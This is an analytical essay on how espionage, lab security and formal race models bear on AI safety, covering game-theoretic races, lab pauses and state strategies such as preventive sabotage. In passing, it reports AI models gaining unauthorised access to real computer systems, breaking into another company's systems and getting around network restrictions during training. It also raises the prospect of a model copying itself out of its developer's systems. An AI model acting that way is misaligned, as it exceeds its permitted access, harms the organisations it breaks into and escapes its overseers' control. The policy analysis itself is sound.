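RAND's classes are based on the assumption that attackers need skilled people. AI that can do some of those people's work lets a smaller group attempt what once required a crime syndicate, and lets a state attack more targets at once. The UK's AI Security Institute found unusually large advances in models' cyber skills in the spring of 2026. *The AI Security Landscape*, from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, argues, partly from the institute's tests, that AI agents can now carry out complex cyber tasks alone, including finding previously unknown weaknesses in software. It adds that the latest improvements continue long-term trends rather than mark a sudden jump.

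In a working draft on AI security policy, ekr (2026) judges that AI currently favours attackers and may continue to do so for some time. Models are already very good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, but the use of AI to secure it has made less progress. Companies also have more to defend as they give AI agents access to their systems, because nobody knows how to make these agents completely secure.

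The leading AI company has an advantage over most potential victims because it can use its best model to look for weaknesses in its own systems before anyone else has a model as good. If its rivals are six months behind, it has six months to fix them, though a thief with older tools may still find a weakness it missed. Dean expects the balance to shift towards defenders by 2028, as AI systems get better at repairing software.

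Better software cannot stop a researcher from talking too much, but AI can help monitor staff. Anthropic wants to have central records of all its critical development work by January 2027, and AI would search them for signs of theft or sabotage. The records would themselves be an attractive target, since they would put in one place much of the information that compartmentalisation is meant to separate.

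A company's own models may also behave like untrustworthy insiders. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. The AI Security Institute reported another, in which a Claude model took unauthorised actions on the internet. In all four cases the testers had deliberately switched off the cyber safeguards, and the models were not stealing secrets for a rival. But *Closing the AI Security Gap* argues that companies' security does not match the abilities of their most advanced internal models, and that such a model might try to copy itself out of the company's systems.

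### What secrecy costs

Strict security can shorten a lead by slowing the leader's own research. In the earlier example of Gan's formula, a rival that did research at half the leading firm's speed ended up five months behind. If security measures slow the firm by 10%, the gap shrinks to four months of progress at the firm's old pace. To restore the original gap, the measures would have to reduce what the rival learns from the firm by a fifth. If the rival does research at 80% of the firm's old pace, they would have to reduce it by half.

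Such a large reduction would be difficult, because rivals also learn from published papers, products and recruits. The experts in the 2026 study mostly agreed that the highest security levels were necessary against the strongest attackers and very costly, but disagreed about whether the benefits would be worth the disruption to a particular company. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* tailors its requirements for level 5 to AI data centres to reduce the cost.

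Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether a company's AI is safe. Anthropic removes details from its public roadmap partly to avoid helping attackers, which is reasonable but prevents readers from checking how good its defences are. Its August 2026 risk report also left out an entire incident. A Claude model that Anthropic had asked to review the report considered that incident among the most informative about alignment, meaning whether AI behaves as its developers intend. The review concluded that Anthropic could have published a version without the sensitive details, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic called the criticism fair.

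Independent evaluators with inside access could provide some of the missing scrutiny, and Anthropic has committed to giving them that access. The evaluators would add a small risk of leaks. At Dean's rate of 0.5%, adding ten evaluators to 100 staff would raise the chance that somebody is compromised from 39% to 42%. Compartmentalisation could reduce this risk, though evaluators may need to see several compartments to judge whether a system is safe.

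The strictest rules may also drive away the researchers the lead depends on. At level 4, staff would have to report personal relationships, follow strict rules on foreign travel and submit publications for review. Researchers who can easily find work elsewhere may leave rather than accept these rules, and they will remember much of what they know. In Dean's forecast, the leading company cuts the number of people with broad access from 2,000 to 300 in four months, partly by firing staff. Up to 1,700 people who lost access would still know what they had learned.

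## Models and tests of how a smaller lead affects safety

A leading project that cannot keep its methods secret will lose some of its lead, and may then neglect safety to stay ahead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) warns that trying to reach AGI first risks a race to the bottom on safety practices and regulation. But a closer race is not necessarily more dangerous, and formal models of such races give conflicting results.

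### When precautions cost speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first AI. Each team has a fixed capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

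A team receives 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e is enmity. At e = 0, a team values a rival's safe win as much as its own, while at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of its closest rival by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the rival can overtake it only by choosing a level below s − Δ, so overtaking is worth at most s − Δ to the rival. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e) × s. The rival therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

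(1 − e) × s ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ / e

The leader chooses the most safety it can have without losing the race, which is Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ/e is more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

In the model, with enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety level is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. The rival then has an expected payoff of 0.2 whether or not it overtakes the leader. Halving the lead to 0.1 lowers the safety level to 0.2 and raises the chance of disaster to 80%. At the same enmity, a lead of 0.5 or more would allow complete safety.

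These leads are measured relative to the delay a project would face in going from no precautions to complete safety, so a lead of 1 equals that whole delay. If complete safety would delay a project by ten months, a two-month lead is 0.2, but if it would take twenty months, the same lead is only 0.1. Reducing the delay from precautions therefore helps as much as lengthening the lead.

Dario Amodei's claim that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead matches the formula at maximum enmity, where the leader's slowdown (s) equals its lead (Δ). At lower enmity, the leader can slow down by more than its lead, because the rival also fears a disaster and would rather lose than take the risks needed to win.

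More competitors usually mean a smaller lead. In the model, each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum μ. If μ is 2 and enmity is 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the average lead from 0.67 to 0.33 and raises the overall chance of disaster from 23% to 45%.

The model depends heavily on its assumption that safety work always slows a project down. Some safety work also makes AI more useful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, made language models easier to control and more attractive to customers. A project has no reason to drop such work when a rival gets close.

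### When knowing a rival's progress adds risk

A strong team takes few risks if it doesn't know that a rival is close behind. Armstrong and colleagues show this with a model that compares teams that know every team's capability with teams that know only their own. In a two-team race where each knows only its own capability, a team with capability c chooses a safety level of c / (1 + e), up to a maximum of 1, where e is the enmity between the teams.

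Suppose enmity is 0.5 and the teams' capabilities are 1.8 and 1.7. If each team knows only its own capability, the stronger one chooses complete safety. If both capabilities are public, the stronger team knows its lead is only 0.1 and chooses a safety level of 0.2. When the capabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, public knowledge instead raises the stronger team's safety level from 0.6 to complete safety, because the team knows how far ahead it is.

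Averaging over all possible capabilities gives the following chances of disaster for two teams.

| Enmity | Maximum capability μ | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 5% | 12% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

Knowing a rival's capability adds most risk when capabilities vary widely (large μ). A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, so the winner will have taken risks only if every team is weak, which is rare when μ is large. Teams that know each other's capabilities take risks when they are close together, which can happen even if both are strong. The first row of the table is an exception to the statement in the abstract of *Racing to the Precipice* that danger increases with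 information, and Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge such cases.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop the assumption that the highest score always wins. They write k for a state's capability minus its safety level, and make the probability that state i beats state j

P = e^(m × kᵢ) / (e^(m × kᵢ) + e^(m × kⱼ))

In this equation, e is the mathematical constant (about 2.718), not enmity, and m measures how decisive the race is. A state whose score is 0.2 higher than its rival's wins 55% of the time if m is 1, 73% if m is 5 and 98% if m is 20. As m grows without limit, the results approach those of Armstrong and colleagues.

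Decisive races are generally more dangerous because a small sacrifice of safety greatly increases the chance of winning. Decisiveness also determines whether public knowledge of capabilities makes a race safer. In simulations with enmity of 0.9 and μ of 1.44, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only if decisiveness (m) is above 6. When luck plays a larger part, two states that know they are close gain little by cutting corners on safety. Public knowledge then makes the race safer, mainly by showing weak states that they are too far behind to compete.

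Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of private information with the missile race of the 1950s. Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States hurried to catch up. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The example shows that a false belief about being behind can speed up a race, but it is weaker evidence about how racing affects safety, since a state can build more missiles without taking less care over each one.

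Emery-Xu and colleagues also argue that the race for the atomic bomb became more decisive as it went on. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing their results. By 1942 the American and British governments were much surer that a bomb was possible, and secrecy and spending increased. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that the Manhattan Project kept taking unnecessary risks after Germany was clearly going to lose the war, so fear of Germany cannot explain all the risks taken.

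### Gambling from behind

States may also be able to wait until they understand a technology better. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that move up through three levels of knowledge at random times. In each period, a state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, a weaker but safer version, or nothing. At the top level, the technology is safe and always works. Below that level, deploying it can win the race, cause a disaster for both states, or fail harmlessly.

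A simplified example shows why a state that is behind might gamble. Suppose it will certainly lose if it waits. The harm to it is 0 if it wins, 1 if there is a disaster and e (its enmity) if it loses. If it deploys now, it has a 20% chance of winning, a 10% chance of causing a disaster and a 70% chance of losing anyway. The expected harm from deploying is 0.1 + 0.7e, which is less than the harm from waiting, e, if e is above one-third.

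A state much further behind might have only a 2% chance of winning with the same 10% risk. It would deploy only if enmity was above 0.83, and otherwise it would give up. If the original state caught up instead, it would understand the same version better and might deploy it with a 1% risk. It would also have more to gain by waiting.

The main result of *Safety Not Guaranteed* is that a trailing state can make the race safer or more dangerous by catching up. If enmity is high and the trailing state is fairly capable, the risk of disaster falls when that state catches up. If enmity is moderate or the trailing state has little chance of winning, the risk rises. When enmity is high, the leader may also deploy early to end the race before its rival causes a disaster.

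Stafford and colleagues disagree with Armstrong and colleagues largely because their models differ on whose precautions matter. In Armstrong's model with public capabilities, the rival stays behind, so only the leader's safety level affects the outcome. In Stafford's model, the trailing state can cause a disaster with its own system. Stafford's assumption fits AGI better if a project can lose control of a dangerous system without having won the race.

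Their model also implies that making a technology safer can backfire. In one example with enmity of 0.3, both states always deploy their most powerful version if each attempt has less than about a 17% chance of causing a disaster. If the chance is above about 20%, neither does, and the overall risk is lower. A programme that stole the leader's safety methods might likewise deploy a system it would otherwise have considered too dangerous. At high enmity this is less of a problem, because states may be willing to deploy the dangerous version anyway.

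The size of the gap also affects whether rivals can agree not to race. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a bargain in which the leader shares some technology and the follower gives up the most dangerous research. When the rewards for winning are high, the bargain works only if the gap is neither too large nor too small. A leader that is far ahead has little need to make concessions, while a follower that is nearly level presumably has too good a chance of winning to drop out. Theft could therefore make an agreement possible or prevent one, depending on how large the gap was before.

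### Effort and expected theft

In a 1987 model of patent races, the economists Christopher Harris and John Vickers found that the leader puts in more effort than the follower, and that effort increases as the gap narrows. Stafford and colleagues cite later work in which a large gap discourages the follower.

In the equation of Emery-Xu and colleagues, a small increase in a state's score raises its chance of winning in proportion to P × (1 − P), where P is its current chance of winning. This product is 0.25 in an even race and 0.09 if the state already has a 90% chance of winning, so extra effort raises the chance of winning nearly three times as much in the even race. A project that gets more money can increase both effort and safety, but the two conflict if they need the same researchers and chips.

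The prospect of theft makes a discovery worth less to the leader. In the earlier example, a rival needs 12 months on average to find a method and 12 to steal it, so theft cuts the leader's expected period of exclusive use from 12 months to six. If each month of exclusive use is worth $100 million, the leader should be willing to spend at most $600 million on the method instead of $1.2 billion.

A state that mainly fears losing may keep spending anyway. It may also deploy sooner, to use its advantage before a spy takes it away. Stafford and colleagues similarly expect that in a world without secrets, anyone with a temporary lead would have a reason to take more risks in the short term.

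But if theft makes every lead temporary, losing the race is less of a disaster. Rendall and colleagues mention analysts who think that espionage could make any advantage from superintelligence short-lived. Enmity in these models depends partly on how much the winner gains over the loser, so a belief that theft is easy could lower enmity. If enmity fell from 0.5 to 0.25, a leader with a lead of 0.2 would raise its safety level from 0.4 to 0.8. It is unclear from the models whether this effect is larger or smaller than that of the temptation to deploy early.

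### What discovery and theft change

Independent discovery and theft both narrow the lead, but they differ in what each side knows afterwards. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat espionage that makes secrecy impossible as a case in which both states know everything. This assumption fits two states that spy on each other successfully. But a one-sided theft gives the thief information about the leader, while the leader may not know it has a close rival.

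Armstrong and colleagues' model can be adapted to this case. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.5, enmity is 0.5, and a rival then cuts the lead to 0.1.

| What happens | Enmity | Winner's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lead stays at 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |
| The rival steals, and the leader doesn't notice | 0.5 | Just under 0.9 | About 10% |
| The rival catches up, and both sides know | 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |
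| The leader discovers the theft, and enmity rises | 0.8 | 0.125 | 88% |

In the second row, the leader keeps taking every precaution because it thinks it is far ahead. The thief knows this and can win by being only slightly less careful. Once the leader knows how close the thief is, both sides cut safety until the thief no longer gains by overtaking. In this example, the leader's discovering the theft adds far more risk than the theft itself.

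A leader that suspects theft may act as if it had occurred. One commenter on *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argued that a project without information about its rivals should assume they are at least as advanced as it is, in which case secrecy gives it no room to slow down. Another pointed out that a project can keep its techniques secret even when its general capabilities are well known. AI companies publish benchmark scores, so a spy may learn much more about how a model works than about how far ahead its developer is.

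The essay concludes that espionage probably increases risk overall, because it narrows leads, spreads information and creates enmity, as Soviet atomic espionage may have done. A narrower gap could sometimes reduce risk, as Stafford and colleagues found, but the essay argues that the added enmity would probably outweigh this. The commenter who doubted that secrecy gives breathing room also doubted that spying creates much enmity, since even allies spy on each other. Higher enmity never reduces risk in any of the three models, so the disagreement is about how much enmity spying creates.

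Near-simultaneous arrival creates a further problem, because two projects would then be running AGI. Emery-Xu and colleagues consider a race in which the loser also conducts dangerous tests. Overall safety becomes

γ × winner's safety + (1 − γ) × loser's safety

where γ is the winner's share of the total effect. Each state still bears the full cost of its own precautions but gets only part of the benefit, so both take fewer. If neither state knows its capability and enmity is 0.9, moving from γ = 1 to γ = 0.5 cuts the chosen safety level by 45%, provided it was below the maximum to begin with.

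All three models leave out attack and sabotage, which a state that is losing might prefer to both gambling and giving up.

### Races to publish protein structures

The best direct test of whether competition lowers quality comes from structural biology. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) uses the Protein Data Bank, a shared database of protein models. The database suits this test because each project has a clear end and objective measures of quality. One measure is resolution, the smallest spacing between layers of a crystal that the experiment can detect.

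Hill and Stein compared proteins by their potential rather than by how crowded the projects were, because scientists choose what to work on. They estimated potential by using what researchers knew beforehand, such as the type of protein and the number of earlier papers about it, to predict how often others would cite its structure. They then compared proteins at the 90th percentile of potential with those at the 10th.

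High-potential proteins were 4 percentage points, or 60%, more likely to be the subject of a race. Scientists finished their structures more than two months faster, and the structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. If quality follows a bell curve, a drop of that size would move a structure from the median to about the 24th percentile.

Important proteins might also be harder to model, which would lower quality even without competition, but controlling for complexity hardly changed the results. Hill and Stein also looked at publicly funded structural-genomics groups, whose mission is to cover many kinds of protein. Only about 20% of these groups' structures appear in a journal, compared with more than 80% of other scientists'. The link between higher potential and lower quality was weaker in the groups' work, which is consistent with pressure to publish first being the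 cause.

Hill and Stein ran a survey experiment with researchers from several fields, randomly varying how competitive they believed a project to be. Those who thought it very competitive said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks. Together with the structural-genomics comparison, this is good evidence that competition itself causes some of the loss of quality.

The study does not test the effect of a smaller lead. The scientists usually can't see how close their competitors are, so they respond to the chance that somebody is close. Their situation resembles independent discovery by secretive projects more than a public race in which the leader can see its lead shrinking.

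The stakes in a race to publish a protein structure are also lower than in a race to AGI. In Hill and Stein (2025), *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, teams that came second received 21% fewer citations. A state that expected to be dominated after losing would have a much stronger reason to hurry. But it would also have more reason to be careful, because an AGI disaster could kill the people who caused it, whereas a poor protein structure does little harm to the scientist who publishes it.

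Later researchers recovered most of the lost quality, though Hill and Stein estimate that improving the poor structures has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. People may not get the chance to correct a serious mistake with AGI.

### Pauses at AI companies

In February 2026, Anthropic adopted a policy that dropped its pledge to pause. Under the new policy, it would no longer stop development if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor. This broadly matches the formula of Armstrong and colleagues, which implies that a company with a smaller lead accepts less delay for the sake of safety.

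Anthropic and OpenAI nevertheless paused some training later that year. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a security test. In August, OpenAI announced that it had stopped part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, according to Axios. It did not start its largest planned training run until 28 August. At the end of August, Anthropic wrote that, after break-ins by its own models, it had suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks.

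OpenAI went further in September, after an agent got around network restrictions during training. It said it would pause all other training, testing and use involving tools for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. Reuters later relayed a report that OpenAI had shelved a model planned for October because of internal safety test results.

Neither company had a comfortable lead. In measurements from the previous year, the lead changed hands within weeks or months, and three American companies still shared it in December. The pauses are therefore evidence against the claim that companies with close rivals will never slow down for safety.

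These pauses are weaker evidence that a small lead has no effect. Nobody knows how long either company would have paused with a two-year lead. The pauses were also partial and mostly short. A company that stopped completely for two weeks would lose a third of a six-week lead, but these companies continued much of their other work. OpenAI and Anthropic also slowed down at around the same time, so each lost less ground to the other. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, two teams that give up the same amount of speed stay in the same order.

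Both companies had reasons besides safety to stop. Their models had broken into other organisations' computers, so carrying on as before could have brought lawsuits, new regulation and the loss of customers. In the race models, a disaster harms everyone, and the winner's only other concern is to stay ahead. A company that expects to bear much of the blame for an accident has another reason to be careful, even if it has lost its lead.

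The public record is also one-sided. Companies announce pauses but rarely disclose that they shortened a test because a competitor was about to release a model, so a count of known pauses would miss these cases.

The companies may also behave differently as AGI gets closer. In 2026 they could expect to release many more models, so a delay of a few weeks was unlikely to decide the race. A company that believed it was a month from AGI, with a rival two weeks behind, would have far more to lose from a two-week pause. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect states to take more risks when they are more certain about what it takes to win.

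## Strategic arguments and simulated races between states

A company with a close rival can cut safety work or release a system early. A state can also take over the company, sabotage the rival's data centres or go to war. The race models omit these state actions, and the evidence on them comes mostly from strategists' arguments and from games in which people play the governments.

### A state with a rival close behind

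Suppose the American government learns that a Chinese project has reached AGI only weeks after an American one. It can't measure the Chinese system's power directly. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its abilities are imprecise, so each government may conclude that it is ahead. Either government may also enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers have already broken into its systems. If AI is speeding up AI research, both will expect the balance of power to shift within months.

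The size of the gap affects each of the government's options differently. The table shows tendencies that follow from the arguments in this section, not measured frequencies.

| Choice | If the gap is small | If the gap is large |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy early | Likelier on both sides, since weeks may matter | The leader can wait, but the follower may gamble |
| Take over private projects | Likelier, to pool chips and staff | Less urgent for the leader |
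| Delegate military decisions to AI | Likelier if both fear being too slow in a crisis | Likelier for a weaker state that fears for its deterrent |
| Sabotage | Likelier, since one success can reverse the order | Has to be massive or repeated |
| Attack openly | Less likely while both think they can win | Likelier from a follower that expects to be dominated |
| Bargain | Hard if the follower expects to win | Hard if the leader sees no need |

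Sabotage, unlike an open attack, only has to delay the rival. If it delays a leader who was two months ahead by four months, that leader falls two months behind and has the same reason to strike back. A leader with a two-year lead would still be 20 months ahead. To catch up, a follower that far behind would have to destroy much of the leader's programme, which is close to starting a war.

Rendall and colleagues worry that a race would encourage states to let AI decide when to launch nuclear weapons. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating such decisions, and automation might appeal to a weaker state that is losing ground. Several governments have given assurances that humans will stay in control. But Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep humans in control, and even a state that did might rely too much on AI advice when it had only minutes to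 decide.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that a state can't race to superintelligence without either losing its lead or inviting an attack. They define superintelligence as AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. For the sake of argument, they accept two assumptions made by people who want the United States to race: that the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, understand this and care most about survival.

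The dilemma follows from those assumptions. China may keep pace if it can steal the American project's research. If it can't, it risks being at America's mercy and has reason to attack the data centres and chip factories before the project succeeds. It can't wait until afterwards, because a decisive American advantage would leave it unable to deter the United States.

China could start with a cyberattack or a limited conventional strike, rather than nuclear weapons, and hope to contain the conflict. Katzke and Futerman think these options make an attack more likely, because the attacker may see less risk of full retaliation.

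They consider three reasons China might leave the American project alone, and reject them all. China might not understand what superintelligence would mean, but then the United States would have no rival to race. The project might stay secret, but its energy use, supply chains and recruitment would be hard to hide. Or China might think it had a good enough chance of winning, but that requires a very close race, in which neither side has time to spare for safety.

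Katzke and Futerman write about superintelligence rather than AGI because AGI might strengthen a state only gradually, as its economy adopted the technology, and this could let rivals keep up. The dilemma they describe therefore applies to near-simultaneous AGI only if AGI soon leads to something much more powerful.

### Restraint and trust

Whether the two states can avoid the race depends on what each would gain by racing alone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a prisoner's dilemma to illustrate the view of people who favour racing. Each state gets 3 points if neither races and 2 if both do. A state that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. Each state therefore scores more by racing, whatever its rival does.

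Katzke and Futerman think the risks of war and of losing control make it a trust dilemma instead, in which a state wants to race only if it expects the other to. In their example, each state gets 10 points if neither races and 1 if both do. A state that races alone gets 2, and the one that holds back gets 0. (Their printed table swaps the 2 and the 0, but the text makes the intended order clear.) If p is the probability that the rival holds back, the expected payoffs are

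holding back: 10p

racing: 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p

Holding back is better if p is above 1/9, or about 11%. With these payoffs, even poor verification could support an agreement. If mutual restraint were worth only 3 points, each state would need to be at least 50% confident that the other would hold back. If a government valued winning alone above mutual restraint, it would again face a prisoner's dilemma.

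Another of their examples shows why a government might race despite knowing the dangers. The United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build it first, which it considers just as bad. So it builds. Now add a probability w that building provokes an equally disastrous war. The total risk of building is

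1 − 0.9 × (1 − w)

This exceeds 20% once w is above about 11%. The decision therefore depends on whether the risk of war is, say, 5% or 15%, and nobody can estimate it that precisely.

### If espionage works

The claim that successful espionage would deprive the leader of a lasting lead is too strong. By the earlier arithmetic, a rival with a tenth of the leader's computing power would still be about ten months behind after stealing every insight. The Soviet Union needed about four years to build a bomb from stolen designs. Stolen weights would close the gap only temporarily, unless they belonged to an AGI that could take over the thief's research. Katzke and Futerman themselves write at one point that theft would cancel only some of the lead.

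Theft may also partly succeed, which the dilemma doesn't account for. Suppose spying leaves China's project six months behind instead of twelve, but getting from AGI to superintelligence takes only four months. China still loses, despite having stolen a great deal. It then has about as much reason to attack as if it had stolen nothing, and its spies may have learned exactly how far behind it is, which would help it decide when to attack.

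### If espionage fails

A rival shut out of the leader's secrets would attack only if its own leaders also believed that superintelligence was near, that an attack could stop it and that the risk of war was worth taking. If there is a 50% chance that they hold each of the first two beliefs, and a 30% chance that they would then accept the risk, the chance of an attack is 7.5%. If the chance of accepting the risk is 50%, the chance of an attack is 12.5%. These inputs are invented, but the results fall on either side of the 11% at which racing stopped making sense in the earlier example.

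Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt each step. Superintelligence is still theoretical, so leaders may dismiss it as science fiction until late. Cyberattacks might not be enough to stop a programme. China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either going to war over activity that looks harmless. Those who think a preventive war unlikely can also point out that the United States did not attack the Soviet programme between 1945 and 1949, when it alone had the bomb, although in that case the stronger state would have been attacking the weaker one.

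But the same authors note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. They think a government might take that risk again rather than let a rival gain a decisive advantage, especially if it could see the rival's AI rapidly improving itself. A crisis over AI could also turn into an unplanned war over Taiwan, which produces a large share of the world's advanced chips.

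The leader's stated intentions also affect the risk. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider preventive war most plausible if the leader can't credibly promise not to use AGI to dominate others. Katzke and Futerman quote Dario Amodei's call for democracies to gain "robust military superiority" through AI. That call is unlikely to reassure Chinese strategists, who value mutual vulnerability, the condition in which neither side can attack without suffering terribly itself.

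Strict security could make an attack easier as well as more tempting. Katzke and Futerman warn that a state that concentrates its project at a few protected sites to keep out spies gives an enemy fewer targets to destroy.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang start from the same danger but argue that it could create stability. If major powers can wreck one another's projects, none can expect to win by racing. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction. A state would begin with espionage and covert sabotage. If those failed, it could escalate to open cyberattacks and finally to bombing data centres.

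Espionage is useful in this scheme because a state can't stop a project it can't see. Security that kept out every spy would weaken the deterrent, unless the leader let its rival inspect the project in some other way.

Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI project is only loosely analogous to nuclear deterrence. A nuclear attack is obvious and its effects are certain enough to frighten any government, whereas a damaged training run may delay a project by only weeks. The defender can spread its work over many sites and keep copies of its weights. The saboteur also has to decide when a rival has gone too far, and the most dangerous step may look like ordinary research. If the saboteur waits for unmistakable evidence, a fast takeoff may be over before it acts.

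Several critics raise such objections. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney replied to the proposal in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, described the changes the proposal would need to meet the usual conditions for deterrence. Rendall and colleagues cite both and leave open whether cyberattacks could work.

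Karl Mueller's chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), describes three kinds of measures a state can take to prevent sabotage. It can harden or hide its facilities so that attacks fail, threaten to retaliate, or offer rivals something that makes peace more attractive, such as shared technology. Threats of retaliation work badly against covert attacks, because a state whose training run fails may not know whether a spy, a faulty cable or its own AI was responsible.

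This kind of deterrence is hardest to maintain in a close race. If a four-month delay can change who is ahead, both sides have much to gain from untraceable sabotage, and each will suspect the other of causing its accidents.

### Whether superintelligence could defeat nuclear weapons

Contrary to a common assumption in this debate, James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, argues in the same collection that AGI would allow neither a first strike that reliably destroyed an enemy's nuclear forces nor a perfect defence against them. No state could test either realistically, and the other side could use decoys, move its weapons at random, disconnect their control systems from outside networks or find other ways to deliver the weapons.

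A first strike would have to be extremely reliable to destroy every launcher. If a state has 100 hidden launchers and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, there is a 63% chance that at least one survives. At 99.9%, that chance is still 9.5%. These figures assume that the outcomes are independent, which would not hold if a cyberattack disabled the whole command system. Fearon proposes countermeasures partly to address this weakness.

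If Fearon is right, losing the race would be much less dangerous for a nuclear-armed state. It might become poorer and weaker than the winner, but the winner couldn't safely invade it. China would have less reason to attack an American project, and the United States would have less reason to race. Fearon sees a greater danger in AGI helping small groups make biological or chemical weapons, and a longer lead would not necessarily prevent that.

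Rendall and colleagues quote Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh, who compare the powers of a superintelligence to those traditionally attributed to gods and suggest that humans are badly placed to judge what it could do. This makes Fearon's conclusion less certain, but it isn't evidence against any of the countermeasures he lists. Mueller makes the more practical objection that leaders act on what they believe, so they might attack to prevent a disarming strike that was never possible.

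### Using a lead to buy time

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a large American lead in *Situational Awareness* (2024), the essay series that includes *Lock Down the Labs*. He expects superintelligence to be about as decisive militarily as nuclear weapons. He argues that with a healthy lead, the United States could give up some of it by slowing down at the critical moment to make its systems safe. It could then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength.

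The race models give this argument some support, since in most of them a leader that knows it is well ahead takes more care. In the main case of Gan's model, a leader six months ahead could pause for a year before its rival caught up. But the leader must first gain its lead, and if it gains six months by neglecting safety work that it then needs six months to do, it is no better off.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also give two arguments that make racing look less harmful. Researchers may need very capable systems to learn how to align them, so slowing AI development might slow safety research too. AI systems could also help with that research, as OpenAI once planned. Both arguments favour reaching capable AI with time left to study it, which a close rival makes difficult.

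Rendall and colleagues think Aschenbrenner assumes too much about both governments. China would have to let the United States reach superintelligence without starting a preventive war, and Washington would then have to intimidate or disarm China without unacceptable losses. The American government would also have to want a safety regime, but Rendall and colleagues note that the Trump administration has said it seeks global dominance in AI and has shown little concern about alignment. They add that an American monopoly could help a would-be dictator in the United States.

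Aschenbrenner's plan also leads into the Manhattan Trap. He wants strict security because theft would destroy the US lead, but the better that security works, the more reason China has to fear that lead.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that racing may make sense for a state whose opponent is certain to race. They consider that certainty implausible and point out that a state's own conduct affects what its opponent does. A government that begins a crash programme because it wrongly believes its rival has one may lead the rival to start one.

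### One Western project or several

Western governments might extend any lead they have by merging their companies' AGI projects. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research organisation Forethought, leans against merging on balance. It argues that a single project would concentrate power dangerously, while the effects on competition and security are uncertain.

If Western AI companies merged their projects, they would no longer have to race each other, and pooling their chips could lengthen their lead over China. But China might respond to an obvious national effort by starting one of its own. A single project could get more help from intelligence agencies to keep out spies, but a spy who got in would find everything in one place. The leading American companies are now weeks or months apart, so a merger would remove the closest rivals. Chinese projects would remain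 about as far behind as before, apart from the effect of the pooled chips.

Katzke and Futerman's worry about concentrated power applies here too. If superintelligence gives a state a decisive advantage over other states, whoever controls the superintelligence has a similar advantage over everyone else in that state. Having several competing projects provides some protection against a coup, though less if one project gets far ahead.

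### Speed and uncertainty

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell, argues that faster AI development could make war less likely, whereas most critics of racing want it to slow down. She thinks the period before AGI is the most dangerous, when governments know that something powerful is coming but can't tell how far their rivals have got or what they would do. A longer period gives governments more chances to miscalculate.

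Kreps also expects AGI to help governments avoid crises. It could forecast how an opponent would interpret a blockade, for example, or what sanctions would do to an economy. If rival states used similar simulations, they might at least agree on the probable consequences of a move. She proposes that states and companies build their own systems and share standards for testing them, rather than use a single world system.

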